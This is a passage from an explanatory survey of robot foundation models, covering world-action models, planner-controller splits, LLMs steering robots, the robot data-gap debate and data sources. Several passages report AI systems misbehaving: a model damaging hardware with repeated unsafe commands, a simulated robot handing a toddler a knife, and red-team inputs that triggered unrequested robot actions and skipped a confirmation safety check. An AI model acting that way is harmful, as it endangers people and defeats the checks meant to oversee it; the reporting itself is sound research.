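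World-action models may also follow instructions less well. A VLA is built on a model that can answer questions, but the video generator behind Fast-WAM and Simple-WAM processes the instruction with a separate text encoder and may not link "an object used to eat soup" to a spoon. The evidence so far is mixed. With reworded instructions, Simple-WAM succeeded 96.2% of the time, LingBot-VA 82.3% and π0.5 80.8%. But the task stays the same in this test, so a policy can partly pass by ignoring the words. When Kapoor and colleagues used a version of LIBERO that changes the task itself, none of their models succeeded more than about 24% of the time. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues found that FastWAM and LingBot-VA nearly always reached for the usual object.

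Training on more varied data seems to help. On DROID, Kapoor and colleagues' policies with a forecast usually completed the requested task in unfamiliar surroundings. In simulation, generating a future led to a 96.7% success rate, compared with 65.0% for π0.5. Ye and colleagues observed that the VLAs they tested often reached for and grasped objects regardless of the instruction, so weak language following is not specific to video models. However, none of these experiments tested the indirect requests that π0.7 handled well.

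### Combining both kinds of pretraining

Developers can combine the two starting points. π0.7 pairs a vision-language backbone with subgoal images from a separate image generator. FLARE, another hybrid, adds a forecasting task to a VLA's training, in which the action expert learns to match a vision-language model's features of future images. FLARE doesn't generate video, but Jo and colleagues list its success rate on RoboCasa as 66.4%, almost the same as Cosmos Policy's.

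LaLa-World goes further by using a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to make the predictions. Song and colleagues convert robot commands into sentences such as "move 2 left and 4 up", so one network can learn from robots that use different commands. The model also learns from captioned videos and from pairs of pictures with an instruction for changing one into the other. This extra material improved its plans and made them less sensitive to the wording of commands. The results for FLARE and for the policy based on LaLa-World come from simulation, so they don't show whether a hybrid on a real robot can combine a language model's ability to interpret unusual requests with a video model's ability to predict movement.

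## The case for separating the planner from the motor controller

A robot has to respond within tens of milliseconds when a cup starts to slip, but it can take several seconds to decide whether the cup belongs in the sink or the dishwasher. Some developers conclude that one network shouldn't do both jobs. They want a large, slow model to interpret requests and plan, a small, fast one to produce movement, and an interface between the two. In *Helix*, the announcement of a 2025 model for humanoid robots, Figure says it wants to avoid having to choose between vision-language backbones, which are general but slow, and movement policies, which are fast but not general.

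A separate planner never trains on actions, so it avoids the erosion of general knowledge that *MotorMind* (2026) lists as a drawback of VLAs. Developers can also replace the planner when a better one comes out.

The difference in speed comes largely from memory. For each pass, a processor has to read all the network's parameters, which usually take up two bytes each. Suppose the processor on a robot reads 250 gigabytes a second:

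| Parameters | Data read per pass | Shortest possible pass | Most passes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.02 GB | 0.08 ms | 12,500 |
| 80 million | 0.16 GB | 0.64 ms | about 1,600 |
| 3 billion | 6 GB | 24 ms | about 40 |
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 56 ms | about 18 |
| 55 billion | 110 GB | 440 ms | about 2 |

Real passes take longer because the processor also has to do the calculations. A planner that writes 50 tokens needs about 50 passes, which would take a seven-billion-parameter model at least 2.8 seconds. This is a major reason most VLAs stay at a few billion parameters. Predicting actions in chunks lets models of that size keep an arm moving, but they still respond late to surprises.

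### Choosing skills and writing code

The simplest interface is a fixed menu of skills, like the one SayCan used, but it limits the robot to movements that someone prepared. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot. Astra succeeded 25% of the time when it picked from predefined motions by their text descriptions, and 90% of the time on a harder test when it steered the arms itself from camera images.

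A planner that writes code has more freedom. To move a cup, its program might find the cup in the image, calculate its position, call a function that plans a path, close the gripper and check the gripper's opening before lifting. The program can repeat steps or try a second grasp without waiting for the language model. But the planner still depends on the functions it can call. *CaP-X* (2026) tested 12 models and found that success rates fell as researchers removed high-level functions supplied by people.

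Newer agents build some of these functions themselves. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026), coding agents write, test and revise a collection of robot tools over many attempts. While the robot works, a general-purpose model uses the result of each tool to choose the next one. Other agents train a new policy for the task. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) cites policies made this way that succeed 99% of the time at dexterous tasks such as organizing a box of pins.

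*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that in August 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 could not connect to a robot dog without help, but that by June 2026 Opus 4.7 was completing the study's tasks alone, about 20 times faster than the fastest human team had.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested such agents on a simulated humanoid in November. Each model practiced a task five times, kept only its notes and code, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Every model could walk the robot to its goal, and most models usually played a melody correctly on a toy piano. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no laundry reached the washing machine. Cloth changes shape when the robot grips it, which is much harder to anticipate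 in a program than piano keys that stay in place.

### A slow and a fast network

Another design connects two neural networks through internal vectors rather than words or code. Its supporters borrow the terms System 1 (fast, automatic thinking) and System 2 (slow, deliberate thinking) from psychology.

| System | Slow part | Fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Helix (Figure) | 7 billion parameters, 7–9 Hz | 80 million parameters, 200 Hz |
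| GR00T N1 (Nvidia) | 1.34 billion parameters, 10 Hz | About 0.9 billion parameters, 120 Hz |
| Fast-in-Slow | 7-billion-parameter model | The last layers of the same model, about 118 Hz |

In Helix, the slow network takes in a camera image, the robot's posture and the instruction, and compresses the relevant information into a single vector. The fast network combines the latest vector with new images and sets targets for the fingers, wrists, torso and head. It sends 22 to 29 commands for every update of the vector, so the vector is often out of date. To prepare the fast network for this, Figure gives the slow network older images than the fast one during training, with a gap that matches the real delay. The company trained Helix on about 500 hours of teleoperation and says that the robot picked up thousands of unfamiliar objects, but it gives no success rate.

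GR00T N1, also from 2025, gives its fast network access to many of the slow model's vectors instead of one. The fast network generates chunks of actions by flow matching. Fast-in-Slow, another 2025 design, uses the last layers of a single large model as the fast part, which therefore inherits some of what the model learned. These layers run more often than the rest and also receive fresh sensor readings. Fast-in-Slow reaches 118 commands a second by predicting eight at a time.

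In 2026, Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* described adding a third network, with ten million parameters, that runs 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced. This network learned from over 1,000 hours of human motion and from practice in simulation, and replaced 109,504 lines of handwritten code. In a four-minute demonstration, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in 61 actions without help.

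### Gemini Robotics ER 2

Google DeepMind's current planner, released in July 2026, is much more loosely connected to the controller. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (ER stands for embodied reasoning) describes a model that takes in text, images, video and sound, outputs only text, and leaves control of movement to any VLA.

If someone asks for a table to be cleared, ER 2 might call a function that sends "put the cup in the sink" to the VLA. It then monitors the video, checks whether the step succeeded, and either repeats it or calls the next one. It can plan the next step while the robot is still moving. It can also use function calls to search Google, check a calendar or direct several robots. The Gadgeteer reported a demonstration in which it coordinated an Apollo 2 humanoid with a two-armed Franka robot.

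Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview* lists a separate version for live streams, and that version can call functions but can't run code. According to The Gadgeteer, ER 2 is off by about a second on average when identifying when something happened in a video. That error hardly matters if the event is a drawer closing, but it could make a robot overfill a glass.

Google DeepMind could improve the planner and the motor controller on different schedules. When it released its new VLA in November, Parada still listed ER 2 as the reasoning model.

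### On the robot or in a data center

Planning tolerates a slow connection better than movement does, so a natural arrangement is to run the planner in a data center and the controller on the robot. Helix, however, runs both of its networks on the robot, each on its own low-power graphics processor. Google DeepMind offers ER 2 as an online service, but Parada explains that it built Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, its smallest VLA, for robots that have to work without an internet connection.

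Physical Intelligence also computes robot movements in the data center. Its customers' robots, in places from Japan to Switzerland, mostly receive their actions over the internet, and some have had connection problems. Real-time chunking can hide a short delay, but if the connection fails for two seconds and the robot has only one second of actions left, it has to stop or switch to a simpler controller.

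### General-purpose models at the controls

Since September, researchers have also tested whether a general-purpose model can steer a robot without a learned controller, though the older results are already out of date. *Embodied GPT-5.1* (Spinelli and Martins, 2026) tested whether a 2025 model could drive a small wheeled robot into a toy penguin. The robot hit the penguin in four of five runs and knocked it over in two. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for two arms, GPT-5.5 succeeded 0.9% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 22.5%, compared with 19.3% for the best trained policy. The trained policy still did much better on precise tasks, succeeding 16.8% of the time against Astra's 4%.

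*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon et al., 2026) tested nine models on a real two-armed robot. The model receives images from three cameras and specifies each gripper's position, orientation and opening. Software calculates the joint angles, limits how far the arm can move, and sends back new images. The model has 40 actions to finish the task. Scores include credit for partial progress, such as 25% for each of three objects placed in a safe and another 25% for closing the lid.

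| Model | Average score | Subtasks per hour | Cost per subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48.4% | 7.1 | $0.97 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.5% | 31.5 | $1.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.2% | 35.5 | $1.22 |

The fastest configuration of Astra completed 54 subtasks an hour at $4.51 each, or about $245 an hour. The best score doubled about every 54 days between July and October, but can double only once more before reaching the maximum. Astra also graded all the trials, including its own.

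The stronger models could often work out what had gone wrong. The bowls had such thin walls that the gripper gave the same reading whether or not it held a bowl, so these models lifted the gripper to check. They did badly when the arm's limits required an unusual strategy. Only six of 180 attempts stood even one bottle upright. In another group's trials, which Leet and colleagues review, Astra damaged the hardware by repeatedly commanding unsafe movements, and the researchers stopped after 33 attempts.

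These tests still separate planning from control, because conventional software turns gripper positions into joint movements. In *Embo-Harness* (2026), general-purpose models succeeded only 20% of the time when they had to specify joint angles themselves, well below their results with gripper positions. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) finds that their main physical weaknesses are grasping, tight alignment and avoiding collisions in clutter. A learned controller could help with all three. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), Astra chose targets and corrected mistakes while π0.5 supplied 85.6% of the control steps.

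Better software around the model can also help. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) describes an agent framework that raised Astra's success at sorting objects by spoken category from 30% to 92%, and at copying a sorting sequence from 36% to 98%. Even with the framework, Astra's success at picking the right object from a moving conveyor reached only 34%.

### When the planner and the controller disagree

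An interface can fail even when the models on both sides work. In November, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion*, reported on four commercial robots: the humanoids AgiBot X2, Unitree G1 and Booster K1, and the robot dog Unitree Go2. In each, a language model plans and smaller software turns its output into movement. The researchers compared what the user meant (I_U), what the language model understood (I_L) and what the execution software understood (I_S), and found two kinds of mismatch:

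- I_U ≠ I_L ≈ I_S: The language model misunderstands the user, and the robot carries out the misunderstanding. For example, someone mentions a street, and the robot starts walking.
- I_U = I_L ≠ I_S: The language model understands the user, but the execution software misreads its answer. A user asked the G1 for a piece of computer code that contained the name of a punch. The model wrote the code as text, and the robot threw the punch.

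Such a mismatch can also bypass safety checks. The Go2 normally requests confirmation before it leaps forward. If the plan doesn't include a leap, the planner doesn't request confirmation, but the execution software may start a leap anyway.

In 133,400 trials, Huang and colleagues found inputs that reliably triggered up to 94% of a robot's available actions without an explicit command. The researchers were searching for failures, so this figure doesn't measure how often the robots misbehave in ordinary use. Some of the faults occurred because the execution software looked for patterns in the planner's text and couldn't distinguish a command from a mention of one. Sending commands through a separate channel should prevent that error, but it wouldn't stop a planner from generating a request that no one made.

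A planner that behaves well in conversation does not necessarily make a robot safe, either. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude models nearly always acted safely in written scenarios but often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot. In a scenario designed to provoke failures, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

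Learned controllers can also depart from the plan by ignoring it. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) points out that a controller that receives the images as well as the plan can learn to do this, much as some VLAs ignore the instruction. A controller that follows the plan may follow it for too long. *StairVLA* (2026) found that a fast network can reuse a plan only for a limited time, because the network's adjustments remain tied to what the slow model planned from older images.

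### The reply from those who train one model

Developers who train a single model argue that planning and movement are hard to separate cleanly. Lifting a heavy pot changes a robot's balance, and a step forward changes what it can reach. Figure itself criticizes older robots that use separate controllers for walking and grasping, because they have to stop and steady themselves each time they switch.

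They also object that a planner trained separately can't learn from failed movements what the robot can do. The difficulty general-purpose models had with the bottles supports this. Helix trains its slow and fast networks together, so errors in the predicted movements also adjust the slow network, which can then learn what information the fast one needs. Supporters of joint training disagree about how far to take it. In π0.7, Physical Intelligence blocks this error signal from reaching the backbone to protect the backbone's knowledge.

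The planner can send the motor controller internal vectors or text. Vectors can carry details that are hard to put into words, but each network learns to work only with the other, so replacing the planner means training again. Text carries less detail, but a new planner can use it immediately. That is a considerable advantage while general-purpose models improve as quickly as they did between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

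## The case that learning from ever more data will not be enough

The approaches described so far all depend on large learned models, which their developers mostly expect to improve with more data. Some experienced roboticists doubt that more data will produce capable robots soon. Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the package-sorting company Ambi Robotics, argues that robot data is far too scarce. Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several industrial robots, argues that much of the data is the wrong kind.

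Both accept that robots should learn. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, Goldberg (2025) even agrees with Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods with enough data and computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. But he questions how soon this will happen. In a UC Berkeley News interview that appears in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he said that humanoid surgeons and butlers would not arrive even within ten years.

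### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg measures all training data in hours. For text, he counts the time a person would need to read it, and for robots, the time that people spent operating them. He credits the idea to Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. In Automated's *Ken Goldberg* (2025), he puts the training data of a large vision-language model at 1.2 billion hours and the largest robot dataset at 10,000. If a year is rounded to 10,000 hours, the calculation is:

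text: 1,200,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 120,000 years

robots: 10,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1 year

The robot data took a little under a year to collect. At that rate, collecting enough to match the text would take over 100,000 years. The figure of 1.2 billion hours for the text is plausible, since a person reading 200 words a minute would cover about 14 trillion words in that time.

The estimate assumes that a robot needs as many hours of data as a language model, that an hour of operation is worth an hour of reading, and that data collection never speeds up. The table changes one assumption at a time.

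| Assumption | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Goldberg's figures | 120,000 years |
| Developers collect 100,000 hours a year | 12,000 years |
| Robots need only as much data as GPT-3 (about 19 million hours of reading) | 1,900 years |
| 1,000 robots record around the clock | 137 years |
| Collection starts at 10,000 hours a year and doubles every year | 17 years |

The second row is already realistic. According to IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics*, the data company Scale AI collected more than 100,000 hours in less than a year. The last row depends heavily on growth. In the 17th year, developers would have to collect about 655 million hours, which would take 75,000 robots working without a break, a large but not absurd number.

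The size of the data gap also depends on the unit of measurement. *From Tokens to States* (2026) compares about a billion recorded samples of actions and their results with ten trillion text tokens, a ratio of 1 to 10,000 instead of 1 to 100,000.

The blog post *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* reaches a much more hopeful answer. It aims for two trillion tokens, as many as the language model Llama 2 was trained on, and assumes that a robot produces ten useful tokens a second. One robot would then need about 6,300 years, which the post raises to 70,000 because much of the recording would be useless. It divides this by 1,000 for a fleet of robots, by 10 for simulated data and by 10 again for human video, which leaves 0.7 years. The last two steps are too generous, because adding ten years of simulation and ten of video to every year of robot data gives 21 times as much data,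 not 100 times. The project would then take 3.3 years. The post acknowledges that its result depends on the different kinds of data adding to one another's value.

Goldberg doubts that simulation and video can supply enough useful data. He agrees that simulation works for walking and flying. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything* reports that Figure generated years of simulated walking practice in a few hours. But handling objects depends on friction and tiny deformations that a simulator can't model accurately, and an error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but Goldberg thinks software can't recover finger movements from it precisely enough for robots to learn from them. He also suspects that robots will need more data than language models, because a command to many joints is more complex than the next word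 in a text.

The estimate is therefore a weak forecast, since a change in the growth rate moves the answer from 120,000 years to 17. It is a better measure of how scarce robot data is, and *Igniting the Real Robot Revolution Requires Closing the “Data Gap”* (Goldberg, 2025) later presented it that way, as a gap of "100,000x". But it doesn't establish how much data a robot needs. A VLA has already learned from the web what a spoon is, and π0.7 could fold shirts after training on a tiny fraction of the hours in Goldberg's target.

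### What video leaves out

The central argument of Brooks's 2025 essay, *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, is that more data would not help if it lacked the information a robot needs. Brooks examines speech recognition, image labeling and language models, three successes that encourage roboticists to collect more data. In each case, people had already worked out how to record the relevant signal. Telephone engineers knew which parts of a sound a listener needs to understand speech, cameras preserved what a viewer needs, and writing preserved words for distant readers. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. Brooks therefore thinks that companies such as Figure and Tesla, which planned to train humanoids on videos of people's hands, were making an expensive mistake.

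Simple physics shows what a video can miss. Two fingers can hold a cup only if friction supports its weight:

2μN ≥ mg

N is the force with which each finger presses, μ describes how well the surfaces grip, m is the cup's mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a cup of 300 grams and a μ of 0.5, each finger has to press with 2.9 newtons. If the cup is wet and μ falls to 0.25, each finger has to press with 5.9 newtons, although the fingers may look the same in both cases.

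People solve this problem largely by touch. Brooks cites research that found about 17,000 pressure-sensitive receptors in the hand, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some detect the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip, so a person can tighten their grip before it falls. Robot touch sensors are much cruder. One common design measures pressure at a grid of points on the finger, and another uses a tiny camera inside the fingertip to film how a soft pad deforms. A force sensor in the wrist measures only the total load on the hand.

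Teleoperation often leaves out touch as well. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who says operators usually can't feel the forces on the robot's wrists and can do little more with its fingers than open and close them. Holson guesses that the resulting precision is one to three centimeters, which is good enough for folding towels but not for buttoning a shirt.

Brooks cites as evidence an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she dropped and fumbled matches and took about four times as long. Touch helped her a lot, but she could light the match with numb fingertips. Her success doesn't show that a robot could learn the task from video, because she could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, and she had learned the task with normal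 touch. However, Black, Galliker and Levine's robot also lit a match, using a type of policy that takes in camera images and joint positions but no touch readings. Joint positions do contain some indirect information about contact, because a finger that stops short of its target has probably met resistance.

Brooks also questions what robots learn. A policy maps the current sensor readings to an action, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He concludes that robots need to learn both the plan and the adjustments.

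Researchers have started to record information that video misses. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that fixes a robot hand to a glove, about ten centimeters from the wearer's hand. The wearer moves the robot's fingers and feels resistance at their joints, while sensors on the robot's fingers and palm record contact. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* reports that Daniela Rus's team, in another MIT laboratory, measures fingertip pressure, muscle movement and gaze while volunteers chop vegetables and pour liquids. These projects support Brooks's view that video is incomplete, but they also suggest a remedy that proponents of learning from data can easily adopt, which is to collect these other kinds of data too.

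### Robots that collect data while they work

Goldberg would start with robots that do one job well enough for customers to pay for them, then use the data those robots record to teach them related jobs, which he calls a data flywheel. To make the robots reliable from the start, he would combine learning with "good old-fashioned engineering", in which engineers divide the problem into modules. One module might find a package, another plan a path to it and another control the motors. Engineers can test each module separately and replace it when they have a better one.

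Many of these modules use physics or statistics that engineers understand well. A Kalman filter, for instance, estimates where an object is by combining a prediction p with a measurement z:

estimate = p + K(z − p), with K = P/(P + R)

P and R are the variances (squared standard deviations) of the errors in the prediction and the measurement. Suppose a program predicts from a conveyor belt's speed that a package is at 50 centimeters, with a standard deviation of 2, and a camera measures 53 centimeters, with a standard deviation of 1. K is then 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, and the estimate is 52.4 centimeters. The filter also gives the estimate's standard deviation, about 0.9 centimeters, so the program can take another picture if the estimate is too uncertain for the gripper. End-to-end policies, which go from images to actions in one network, don't usually provide such a measure of uncertainty.

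Ambi's sorting machines combine both methods. Ambi Robotics' *The Art of Grasping* explains that the grasping software learned in simulations that the developers made harder than reality. It also explains that the arms use suction cups, which suit flat, smooth packages. The machines drop a package a few times an hour, and a person then helps. In four years, the machines together sorted over 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data, 19 times as many hours as π0's training data. Ambi used the data to develop a machine that stacks packages. Goldberg's other example is Waymo, whose robotaxis drive themselves but get help from remote staff in unfamiliar situations.

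Deployed robots currently collect far less data than Goldberg's target of 1.2 billion hours. Ambi's robots collect about 48,000 hours a year, and at that rate they would need about 25,000 years to reach it. Their data is also narrow, and they still can't pick up an unpredictable mixture of objects. Relying on deployed robots for data works only if fleets grow quickly and each job leads to a sufficiently different one. Sorting packages may lead to stacking them, but washing dishes is a very different task.

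Newer systems use engineering to make up for weaknesses in learned models. *TiPToP* (2026) combines ready-made vision and grasping models with a planner and needs no training on the particular robot. In *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (2026), Choe, Vinodh Sangeetha and colleagues observed that VLAs do badly at long household tasks even after fine-tuning on large amounts of teleoperation data. They added a planner that finds distant or hidden objects and drives the robot to them, and left the handling to the VLA. Without further training, this raised progress on the BEHAVIOR-1K benchmark by 113% relative to a leading end-to-end VLA, so a robot that had completed 10% of a task would now complete about 21%. Engineering can therefore help now, but a larger VLA might still learn to find the objects itself.

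### Replies and early tests

The two sides met at a robotics conference in May 2025 for a debate titled "data will solve robotics and automation", which Goldberg moderated. Rus argued that physical models work in controlled surroundings but fail outside them, and that nobody can write down the physics of folding laundry. Russ Tedrake of MIT described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers previously had to program. Leslie Kaelbling, on the other side, warned of "systems that work, until they suddenly don't". The two sides disagreed less than the title suggested. Tedrake said that robots would probably need both data and models, and that they needed sensors for force and touch.

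Some of the sceptics' claims have since become harder to defend. In September 2025, Goldberg said that no robot could pick up a wine glass or change a light bulb. Ten months later, Gemini Robotics 2 could usually unscrew a bulb. General-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra have also controlled robot arms without the huge robot dataset in Goldberg's calculation. But conventional software turned the models' instructions into joint movements, so this result also supports his case for engineering.

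Other evidence can be read either way. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, describes π0.7's test with the air fryer as a near success. Supporters see the beginning of general ability, while sceptics can point out that the robot needed spoken coaching to finish. The same summary cites a prediction by Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, that humanoids would reach human-level ability in 2026, but they were still far from it in the autumn.

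Wang Xingxing, the founder of the humanoid maker Unitree, largely agrees with Brooks about the obstacle. He said in November that models still handle contact with the physical world poorly, a problem he calls the "last few millimeters" (古月, 2026, *机器人开始“上班”了，但“顶班”还差最后几毫米*). He expects a solution within one to three years, whereas Brooks expects it to take more than ten years for humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be used profitably for the first time.

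### From demonstrations to paid work

We can't tell from videos of robots which forecast is better. *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) points out that a video may show the only success in 100 attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid difficulties. Sales are a better test, because customers have to decide whether a robot is worth its price.

Manufacturers shipped about 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to figures 古月 cites from the research firm Counterpoint. More than 60% went to entertainment, education and data collection, and another 19% guided visitors. Only roughly 4,000 went to manufacturing (13%) and logistics (5%). Factories already use five million robots, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026).

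古月 also reports that one manufacturer's robots produced as much in an hour as a person does in 30 to 42 minutes. Such a robot could still be worthwhile if it were cheap and worked at night, but robot hands wear out quickly. Advanced hands with touch sensors cost more than 100,000 yuan and last a few weeks to three months in continuous industrial use. One company's cheaper hands broke after lifting five kilograms about 50 times. A robot might learn from better training data to put less strain on its fingers, but the data would not make the fingers themselves more durable.

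Companies that sell the models are at an early stage too. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg's sources, that the company was negotiating in October to raise money at a valuation of about $20 billion but had no revenue. Physical Intelligence says that applications such as surgery or warehouse automation each require "an entire company", which is why it offers its models to other developers. Skild AI, which also develops software for robot learning, says its annualized revenue has passed $100 million. Investors clearly expect general models to pay off, but these figures don't show how much of the work in each application is still engineering.

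### Results that would favor one side

Wang's proposed test of general ability requires a robot to complete about 80% of tasks in about 80% of unfamiliar settings, following spoken or written instructions. If an end-to-end policy passed with far less data than Goldberg's target, his comparison with language models would be much weaker. His case would be stronger if end-to-end policies stopped improving as their data grew, while systems with planners kept improving and took on new kinds of paid work.

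Researchers could test Brooks's argument by training two versions of a policy on the same demonstrations and giving only one touch readings. Holson suggests suitable tasks, such as hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out and fastening a button, or cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. If the version without touch caught up as researchers added demonstrations, Brooks would be wrong about what video leaves out. A lasting difference would support him, though developers could then collect touch data on a large scale. His forecast is easier to check, because a profitable fleet of dexterous humanoids before autumn 2035 would refute it.

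## Where the training data comes from and how far it scales

Goldberg and Brooks doubt that developers can collect enough robot data of the right kind. Many developers have responded by supplementing teleoperation with sources that don't require a robot: hand-held grippers, first-person video of people at work, ordinary web video and simulation. These sources are usually cheaper per hour, but each lacks something a policy needs.

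| Source | What it records | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Images, joint angles and the robot's actual commands | Usually touch, natural speed and a wide range of places |
| Hand-held grippers | Images, the gripper's path and its opening | The robot's arm and its joint commands |
| First-person video | Hands and objects, from the wearer's viewpoint | Commands, forces and the robot's body |
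| Web video | Objects, actions and places from any angle | The same, plus depth and a steady viewpoint |
| Simulation | Everything the program computes, including forces | Accurate contact and the variety of real homes |

### Robots and hand-held grippers

Teleoperation records exactly the observations a policy will receive and the actions it will produce, but it is a slow way to collect data. Generalist, a startup that trains robot models, points out that operators often have a poor view and have to wait for the robot to respond, so they move less fluidly than they would with their own hands.

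Public collections are small. davidlxu (2026), in *[Paper Notes] DreamDojo*, lists 350 hours for DROID and 2,900 for AgiBot-World, another large set of robot recordings. Companies have collected more. LingBot-VLA, for example, improved steadily as its data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, according to Kadam and Parsa. To combine recordings from different robots, developers convert them to a common format. *ZimaBlue* represents every action as 100 numbers, with fixed places for each arm, gripper and hand. DROID's single arm fills 17 of them, and the rest are left out of training.

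A hand-held gripper has fingers like a robot's, but a person moves it directly. A camera films the work while the device records its own path. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes Generalist's version, a pair of wearable pincers called "data hands". The company had collected more than 500,000 hours by April 2026. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours also come from hand-held grippers, according to topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*.

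These recordings leave out the robot's arm. A person may reach around a shelf in a way that the robot's elbow doesn't allow. Developers can train the policy to output gripper positions, let conventional software calculate the joint angles, and then fine-tune on a real robot. Xiaomi used over 10,000 hours of robot data for fine-tuning. Sources classify the recordings differently, and *ZimaBlue* describes Xiaomi's 100,000 hours as real-robot data.

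### Video of people

First-person video is even cheaper. Topicqueue describes an open design for a head-mounted recorder with less than $200 of parts. The video doesn't include robot commands, but developers have several ways to make up for this.

One way is to track the hands and treat their movement as the action. In November, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoStudy*, used a format that suits both people and robots. Each hand has one wrist and five fingertips, and each of these has three numbers for position and six for orientation, which makes 108 numbers for two hands. A wrist's movement is

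Δp(t) = Rᵀ (p(t) − p(0))

where p is the wrist's position and R is the camera's orientation at the start of the action chunk. The formula expresses how far the wrist has moved to the right, down or forward from the camera's point of view. "Ten centimeters forward" then has the same meaning for a person and a robot.

Hand tracking makes mistakes, especially when an object hides the fingers. *Latent actions* avoid the need for tracking. One network compresses the change between two video frames into a short code, and a second network reconstructs the later frame from the earlier one and the code. The code therefore has to contain whatever caused the change, such as the hand moving left. Developers then train a decoder on a smaller amount of robot data to convert these codes into commands. *DreamDojo* (2026) applies latent actions to 44,000 hours of first-person video. Another project, Ego2Robot,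 converts human video into training data for 15 robot bodies and has produced 18,561 hours this way, according to topicqueue. World-action models can also learn from video frames alone.

The amount of video used for training has grown quickly. EgoDex, a public collection of hand movements, has 829 hours. Nvidia used 20,000 hours for its VLA GR00T N1.7, and the Chinese retailer JD used 53,000 for JoyAI-RA 0.5. *ZimaBlue* used 120,000 hours of human and robot video, and DYNA-2 used over a million. But these totals aren't fully comparable, because developers filter their video differently. Yuan and colleagues, for example, kept only 1,848 of about 18,000 hours.

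Ordinary web video is far more plentiful. Goldberg's figure of 35,000 years for YouTube is about 300 million hours. Wing VC's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics* notes that such video usually lacks specific information about depth and forces, and mostly reaches robots indirectly, through a pretrained vision-language model. A few companies use it more directly. Rhoda AI pretrains on hundreds of millions of web videos, then adapts its model to a robot with as little as 10 to 20 hours of recordings. How much web data helps a VLA depends on the task. Kadam and Parsa report that in tests of π0.5, web data mainly helped with objects missing from the robot recordings, and its effect on overall success was not statistically significant. Data from other robots and places mattered more in unfamiliar homes.

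### Simulation

A simulator supplies exact commands and forces, and copies of it can run in parallel. Nvidia used 780,000 simulated trajectories for GR00T N1, and the Qwen-VLA team used 7.2 million. If a trajectory lasts 30 seconds on average, those datasets would contain 6,500 and 60,000 hours, respectively.

The main problem is contact, as Goldberg argued. A recent test called GAUGE, which topicqueue summarizes, compared three physics simulators with measured movements of real objects in 14 groups of tasks, and none was accurate in all of them. The largest errors came from sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and soft objects that change shape. Video generators are not a ready substitute for a simulator, because the six that GAUGE tested got accelerations and momentum transfer wrong even when the objects' paths had roughly the right shape.

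Developers often vary the simulated friction, weights and lighting at random, so the policy learns to cope with a range that hopefully includes the real values. This works well for walking but less well for tucking in a shirt, where the simulated cloth may move in the wrong way, not just by the wrong amount.

### What a scaling law predicts

In language modeling, more data brings a predictable improvement. OpenAI researchers showed in 2020 that if the network is large enough, its loss on new text closely follows

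L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

D is the number of training tokens, and D_c and α are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. OpenAI found α to be about 0.095, so training on ten times as much text reduces the loss by about 20% (10⁻⁰·⁰⁹⁵ ≈ 0.80). Later versions of the formula add a constant for the part of the loss that no amount of data can remove. Developers can fit such a formula, called a scaling law, to a few small models and estimate how well a much larger one will perform before paying to train it. This helped to justify enormous datasets. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites an estimate that datasets have doubled in size about every six months since the early 2010s, and that the biggest models now learn from tens of trillions of tokens.

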